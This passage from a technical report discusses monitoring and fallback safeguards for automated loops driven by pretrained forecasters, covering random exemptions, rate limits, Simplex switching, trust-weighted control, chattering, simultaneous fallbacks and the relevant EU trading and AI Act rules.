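A shadow baseline can make this worse. If it repeats the last outcome, which was 100 MW with the cuts, it appears perfect, and an operator who trusted the comparison would switch to it.

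Holding back some actions corrects the comparison. Suppose the retailer exempts a random 5% of homes from the cuts each evening. If those homes use 7.5 MW, all homes would have used about 150 MW without cuts. By this measure, the forecaster has no error and the baseline is wrong by 50 MW. The exempt homes should change daily so that no household always misses the programme's benefits. In some systems, better measurement, such as counting each client request once, makes holding back actions largely unnecessary.

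The evidence for withholding actions comes from medicine, not from pretrained forecasters. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers warnings that a patient will be readmitted to hospital. Follow-up care can prevent the readmission and make a correct warning look false. The monitor's designers therefore have to specify which risk it checks, such as the risk without a follow-up appointment, and may need data from patients whose treatment was deliberately varied.

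Data from warnings that operators don't act on accumulate slowly. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings a month, 40% of them correct, and the operator takes no action on ten chosen at random. After one month, the estimated share of correct warnings has a standard error of 15 percentage points. Reducing that error to five points takes about 96 cases, or nearly ten months.

Withholding an action is sometimes too dangerous, as with a seriously ill patient or a grid close to a blackout. A monitor can then use only the cases in which nobody acted anyway. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) notes that this works best when treatment does not exclude the patients for whom the model has deteriorated most. If doctors treat everyone the model rates as high-risk, the monitor has no untreated patients in that group with which to check the model's accuracy.

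## What should take over when a forecast cannot be trusted?

A monitor that scores forecasts often raises an alarm only after harm has begun, so an automated loop also needs protection that works without an alarm. Some safeguards limit the effect any forecast can have, while others replace the forecast with a simpler or more conservative fallback. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from robots, cloud products and theory, not from pretrained forecasters. Two exceptions are the limits on supply temperature in the heat-pump simulation and CloudAdv's sizing rule.

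### What does each design protect against?

| Design | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on actions and their rate of change | A single absurd forecast | Slow response to real changes |
| Forecasts that can add capacity but not remove it | Removals caused by low forecasts | Idle capacity |
| Seasonal or reactive baseline | Defects in the forecaster | Lower accuracy or a slower response |
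| Ensemble of unlike models | An error by one model | More computing |
| Handover to a person | Situations that the designers did not foresee | Time, staff and training |

A limit on the rate of change mainly delays the effect of a bad forecast. Suppose 49 servers are running and a bad forecast calls for 30. If the software can remove ten servers every five minutes, the fleet reaches 30 five minutes after the first removal. With a limit of two, it takes 45 minutes, which is long enough for an engineer to step in. If demand really has fallen, the limit of two wastes about seven server-hours, or $7 at $1 per server-hour.

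Adjusting forecasts more slowly can also stabilize feedback. In the second electricity retailer's loop, where each forecast repeated the last outcome and b was −1.2, the swings grew. If the software moves only halfway from its old forecast to the latest outcome, each round multiplies the gap by 1 + 0.5 × (−1.2 − 1) = −0.1, so a gap of 10 MW shrinks to 1 MW in one round. However, the software also responds more slowly when demand really changes.

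According to AWS's *How predictive scaling works*, Amazon's cloud service adds servers when a forecast shows load rising but does not remove them when a forecast shows load falling. Removing servers requires a separate reactive policy, and the service uses whichever policy gives the higher number. If the forecast gives eight servers and the reactive policy gives ten, the service runs ten. AWS does not describe its model as a pretrained forecaster, but the same rule would work with one.

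An inexact prediction can still leave a service with too little capacity under this design, although AWS's blog describes the design as "eliminating the risk". A low forecast can't remove servers, but it leaves the service dependent on the reactive policy, which starts new ones only after the load has risen. The forecast also uses at most 14 days of history. On 4 January 2021, when Slack's traffic jumped after the holidays, those 14 days would have begun on 21 December and contained little normal traffic.

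By default, the forecast cannot increase the fleet beyond a fixed maximum size. Customers can let the maximum rise automatically, but AWS warns that it then stays raised until someone lowers it. One excessive forecast can therefore leave a higher limit in place for later forecasts.

Adding capacity is the safe choice for servers, and usually for power plants, but in many other systems neither adding nor reducing is safe. Even reducing positions can be risky for a trading fund, because in August 2007 many funds probably did so at the same time and deepened one another's losses.

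A baseline gives little protection if it uses the same faulty data. In Zhao and colleagues' fault tests on electricity data, the error from repeating the last value rose almost as high as TimesFM's. A fallback for sensor faults therefore needs to use a different measurement, such as the number of failed requests.

An ensemble has a similar weakness. Taking the median of three forecasts would remove a single erratic one, such as Moirai's on the Huawei data, but not an error that all three models share. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement is a useful warning.

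People can handle situations that no rule covers, as PJM's operators did when they decided against an emergency procedure that would have drained their reservoirs. But those operators had hours to prepare for the worst of the storm. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to understand an alarm, an autoscaler that acts every five minutes will make four decisions in that time, so an automatic fallback has to run in the meantime.

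### Why does the switch have to come early?

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they cannot fully verify. An advanced controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified safety controller when it detects danger. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. A pretrained forecaster and its policy would together be the advanced controller.

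The decision module checks the state of the system, so it does not have to work out whether the forecast is wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of state:

- An **admissible** state satisfies all the safety limits.
- A **recoverable** state is an admissible one from which the safety controller can keep the system recoverable from then on.

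A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time. The system must therefore switch to the fallback while its state is still recoverable.

For a pool of servers, the boundary depends on the start-up time. Suppose that new servers need ten minutes to start, the decision module checks the load every five minutes, and the load never rises faster than 40 requests per second each minute. Then

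spare capacity needed = fastest rise × (start-up time + time between checks)

which is 40 × (10 + 5) = 600 requests per second, or six servers. Of these, 400 cover the wait for new servers, so any state with at least that much to spare is recoverable. The other 200 are a margin for the five minutes before the next check. The decision module switches when spare capacity falls below 600.

At 07:00 the load is 4,200 and 48 servers can handle 4,800. The forecaster predicts a flat load because it copies yesterday's readings, which came from a stuck meter, so the policy orders no servers. The load then rises at its maximum rate. Once the safety controller takes over, it removes no servers and orders enough new ones to keep up with that rise.

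| Time of switch | Spare capacity at that time | New servers ready | Largest shortage before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:05 | 400 | 07:15 | None |
| 07:10 | 200 | 07:20 | 200 |
| 07:20, the first reading above capacity | −200 | 07:30 | 600 |

The rule switches at 07:05, just in time. An alarm triggered by failed requests goes off 15 minutes later. The same reasoning applies to power plants, which can take many hours to start. During Winter Storm Elliott, a more cautious plan would have had to begin well before the first evening of the storm.

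This protection requires keeping spare servers at all times, six in this example. It also depends on an assumed maximum rate at which load can rise, which a new customer or a retry storm can exceed.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state and both the safety controller and the decision module work correctly. The original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the meter sticks at 4,200 again today, the decision module will calculate a margin of 600 all morning and never switch to the safety controller.

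Other versions of the design differ in how they set the boundary and what happens when the system reaches it. In the driving study, software calculates every position the car could reach within a short time and switches to the safety controller if any position touches an obstacle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, an aircraft system whose safety controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts switching with shielding, which rejects or modifies individual actions and leaves the advanced controller in charge. A shield for the server pool would block removals that leave less than 600 to spare.

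A cautious boundary wastes some of the advanced controller's ability, because the safety controller takes over in states that are not dangerous. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this loss in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by choosing among several safety controllers according to the situation. Their design kept a path-following system safe when they injected faults and when the advanced controller was one that had learned by imitation. This is evidence that Simplex can work with a learned controller, but not that it can work with a pretrained forecaster.

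### How much should a controller trust a forecast?

A controller can also follow a forecast partly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, study a system whose next state depends linearly on its current state, the action and an outside disturbance. The cost grows with the square of the state and of the action. For a charging station with a battery, the state could be the gap between the battery's charge and its target, and the disturbance could be the energy that arriving cars take. The controller receives predictions of the disturbances and chooses

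action = reaction to the current state + λ × preparation for the predicted disturbances

The trust parameter λ ranges from 0, where the controller ignores the predictions, to 1, where it follows them completely.

Li and colleagues judge a controller by its competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio of its cost to OPT, the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the disturbances. Two properties follow from this ratio:

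- **Consistency** is a limit on the ratio when the predictions are perfect. A 1-consistent controller then does as well as possible.
- **Robustness** is a limit on the ratio that holds however wrong the predictions are.

For a fixed λ, they prove that the ratio is at most

1 + 2‖H‖ × min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT }

Here ε is the prediction error, with each miss weighted by its effect on the actions. W measures the size of the predictions with the same weighting, and ‖H‖ and C are constants of the system. In the first expression in the braces, raising λ increases the penalty for wrong predictions but reduces the penalty for ignoring good ones. The second expression limits the damage from a very large ε, but this limit is loose if λ and the predictions are large.

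The table shows the upper limit on the ratio for an illustrative case where 2‖H‖ = 1, C = 1, and W is large enough that the first expression is the smaller.

| Trust in the predictions | Perfect predictions | ε equal to OPT | ε four times OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Best λ for each column | 1 (λ = 1) | 1.5 (λ = 0.5) | 1.8 (λ = 0.2) |

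A simple switch can meet the definitions of both consistency and robustness and still be of little use. Li and colleagues analyze a controller that follows the predictions until their accumulated error crosses a threshold, then ignores them permanently. With a tiny threshold, it is perfectly consistent and almost as robust as any controller without predictions. But every real forecast has some error, so this controller would stop using even a very good forecaster almost immediately.

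Because nobody knows ε in advance, the main method learns λ from past predictions. In the simplest case, if disturbances have been about 60% as large as predicted, λ settles near 0.6. The limit on the ratio then levels off as ε grows, but it includes an extra term that is larger when the disturbances and predictions vary more over time.

That extra term matters when conditions change. Suppose 1,000 disturbances of equal size were predicted correctly, and then the disturbances stop but the predictions continue. After 50 wrong predictions, the simplest version of the rule still gives λ = 1,000 / 1,050, or about 0.95. Because λ falls slowly after a long record of accuracy, a practical version would have to give recent errors more weight.

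Li and colleagues simulated a robot following a path, a charging station with a battery, and a pole balanced on a moving cart. They added random prediction errors and reported the worst runs. In the first two tasks, the learned λ did nearly as well as whichever of several fixed values turned out best. None of the predictions came from a pretrained forecaster.

The theory also assumes that the controller has an exact model of how its actions affect the system. Chronos-2 underestimated the effect of heating, and blending does not correct that kind of error. Some actions, such as starting a power plant, can't be blended because they are all-or-nothing.

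### How do fallbacks fail?

Frequent false alarms can make the fallback the normal controller. For example, the monitor that counts misses among the last 20 outcomes raises about 12 false alarms a day. If each alarm triggers two hours of fallback, the fallback could run all day. Engineers may then raise the threshold or switch off the alarm.

Another failure is chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, which Jäger and colleagues describe as a weakness of safety filters. In the server pool, the safety controller might raise spare capacity from 400 to 800. The forecaster then resumes control and removes servers until spare capacity drops below 600, and the safety controller takes over again. In the AWS outage of October 2025, chattering health checks took working capacity out of service. One remedy is to set a higher threshold for returning control to the forecaster than for taking it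 away, for example by requiring spare capacity of 1,000 for half an hour. AWS recommends a warm-up period after each addition, during which the software removes no servers even if a reactive policy would normally remove them.

A fallback that rarely runs may not work when it is needed. In Slack's outage, the service that prepares new servers failed when the autoscaler needed it. A fallback's settings can also become outdated as demand grows. AWS lets customers run a new forecaster in a forecast-only mode before it controls anything, and operators could test a fallback the same way, by recording its decisions every day. Occasionally letting it control part of the fleet would also test the systems that carry out those decisions.

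Operators also need practice at manual control. If a loop needs it twice a year and ten people share the duty, each does it about once every five years. Nobody appears to have measured how much skill operators lose when a pretrained forecaster does the routine work. Even regular practice doesn't guarantee good judgment, since PJM's staff adjusted forecasts every day and still made the one for 24 December 2022 worse.

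The most serious failure may occur when many users trigger the same fallback at once. Suppose 200 battery operators, each supplying 5 MW, use the same pretrained forecaster and the same alarm threshold. If the alarm makes them all stop, the grid loses 1,000 MW at once. Automatic pauses at trading firms had a similar effect in the flash crash of 2010.

Different thresholds or random delays would spread the switch over time, but a delay leaves less time for recovery. In the server example, a random delay of up to five minutes before the safety controller acts would require another 200 requests per second of spare capacity.

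### What do the rules require?

Firms that trade automatically in the EU have had detailed obligations since 3 January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires them to

- set limits on prices, order sizes and positions before they deploy an algorithm,
- block orders outside set price ranges, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff restarts it,
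- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event,
- be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately (the "kill functionality"),
- be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and
- test every year whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months.

These rules apply whatever model produces the forecast, and a firm remains fully responsible for software it buys. They address several of the failures in the flash crash, such as an algorithm that sells regardless of price. But cancelling orders does not undo trades or close positions. Each firm also tests its own systems and cannot tell how many others will shut down at the same moment. The rules therefore do not address simultaneous shutdowns among firms that share a model or an alarm threshold.

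The EU's AI Act places its strictest obligations on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once to qualify.

Most forecasters probably fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which accompanies draft guidelines, lists energy-demand forecasts for optimizing a grid and predictions of network load as not high-risk. It also lists a system that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision as not high-risk, although it states that errors "can affect grid stability". A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk, so forecasting alone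 does not exempt a system.

It is less clear how a fully automated loop would be classified. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for performance optimization or automation unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A forecaster that can cause a blackout without a person intervening might meet that test, whereas the Commission's imbalance example assumes human supervision.

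The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards that would help companies comply are still unfinished.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, which companies can achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. But its provision on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A pretrained forecaster with frozen weights arguably falls outside this provision, even though its own actions shape the data in its context window.

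### Which safeguard fits which failure?

The last column of the table rates the evidence that each failure occurs, not the evidence that the safeguard works. Evidence is "direct" if it comes from pretrained forecasters and "indirect" if it comes from the same mechanism in other systems.

| Failure | Monitor | Fallback | Evidence of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck or faulty sensor | Repeated readings; comparison with a second sensor | Baseline that uses another measurement | Moderate, direct: tests on damaged data, with no actions |
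| Change of regime | Recent interval coverage | Timestamp router for known regimes; extra capacity for new ones | Moderate, direct: tests on traffic and other data, with no actions |
| Wrong estimate of an action's effect | Small deliberate variations in the action | Narrow limits around a reference controller | Moderate, direct: simulations |
| Feedback from actions | Random exemptions from the action | Smaller adjustments in each round | Moderate, indirect: theory and the Texas grid |
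| Errors shared by many users | Comparison of errors and positions across users | Other sources of information; varied thresholds and delays | Direct for similar errors between models; indirect for the harm, from markets |
| Meter that misrepresents demand | Failed requests; client requests without retries | No removals; limits on incoming work | Strong, indirect: cloud outages |
| Outdated plan | Age of the plan at the moment of action | Rejection of the plan; current capacity stays | Limited, indirect: one AWS outage |
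| Chattering between controllers | Number of switches per hour | Higher threshold for returning; minimum time in fallback | Limited, indirect: control research and one AWS outage |
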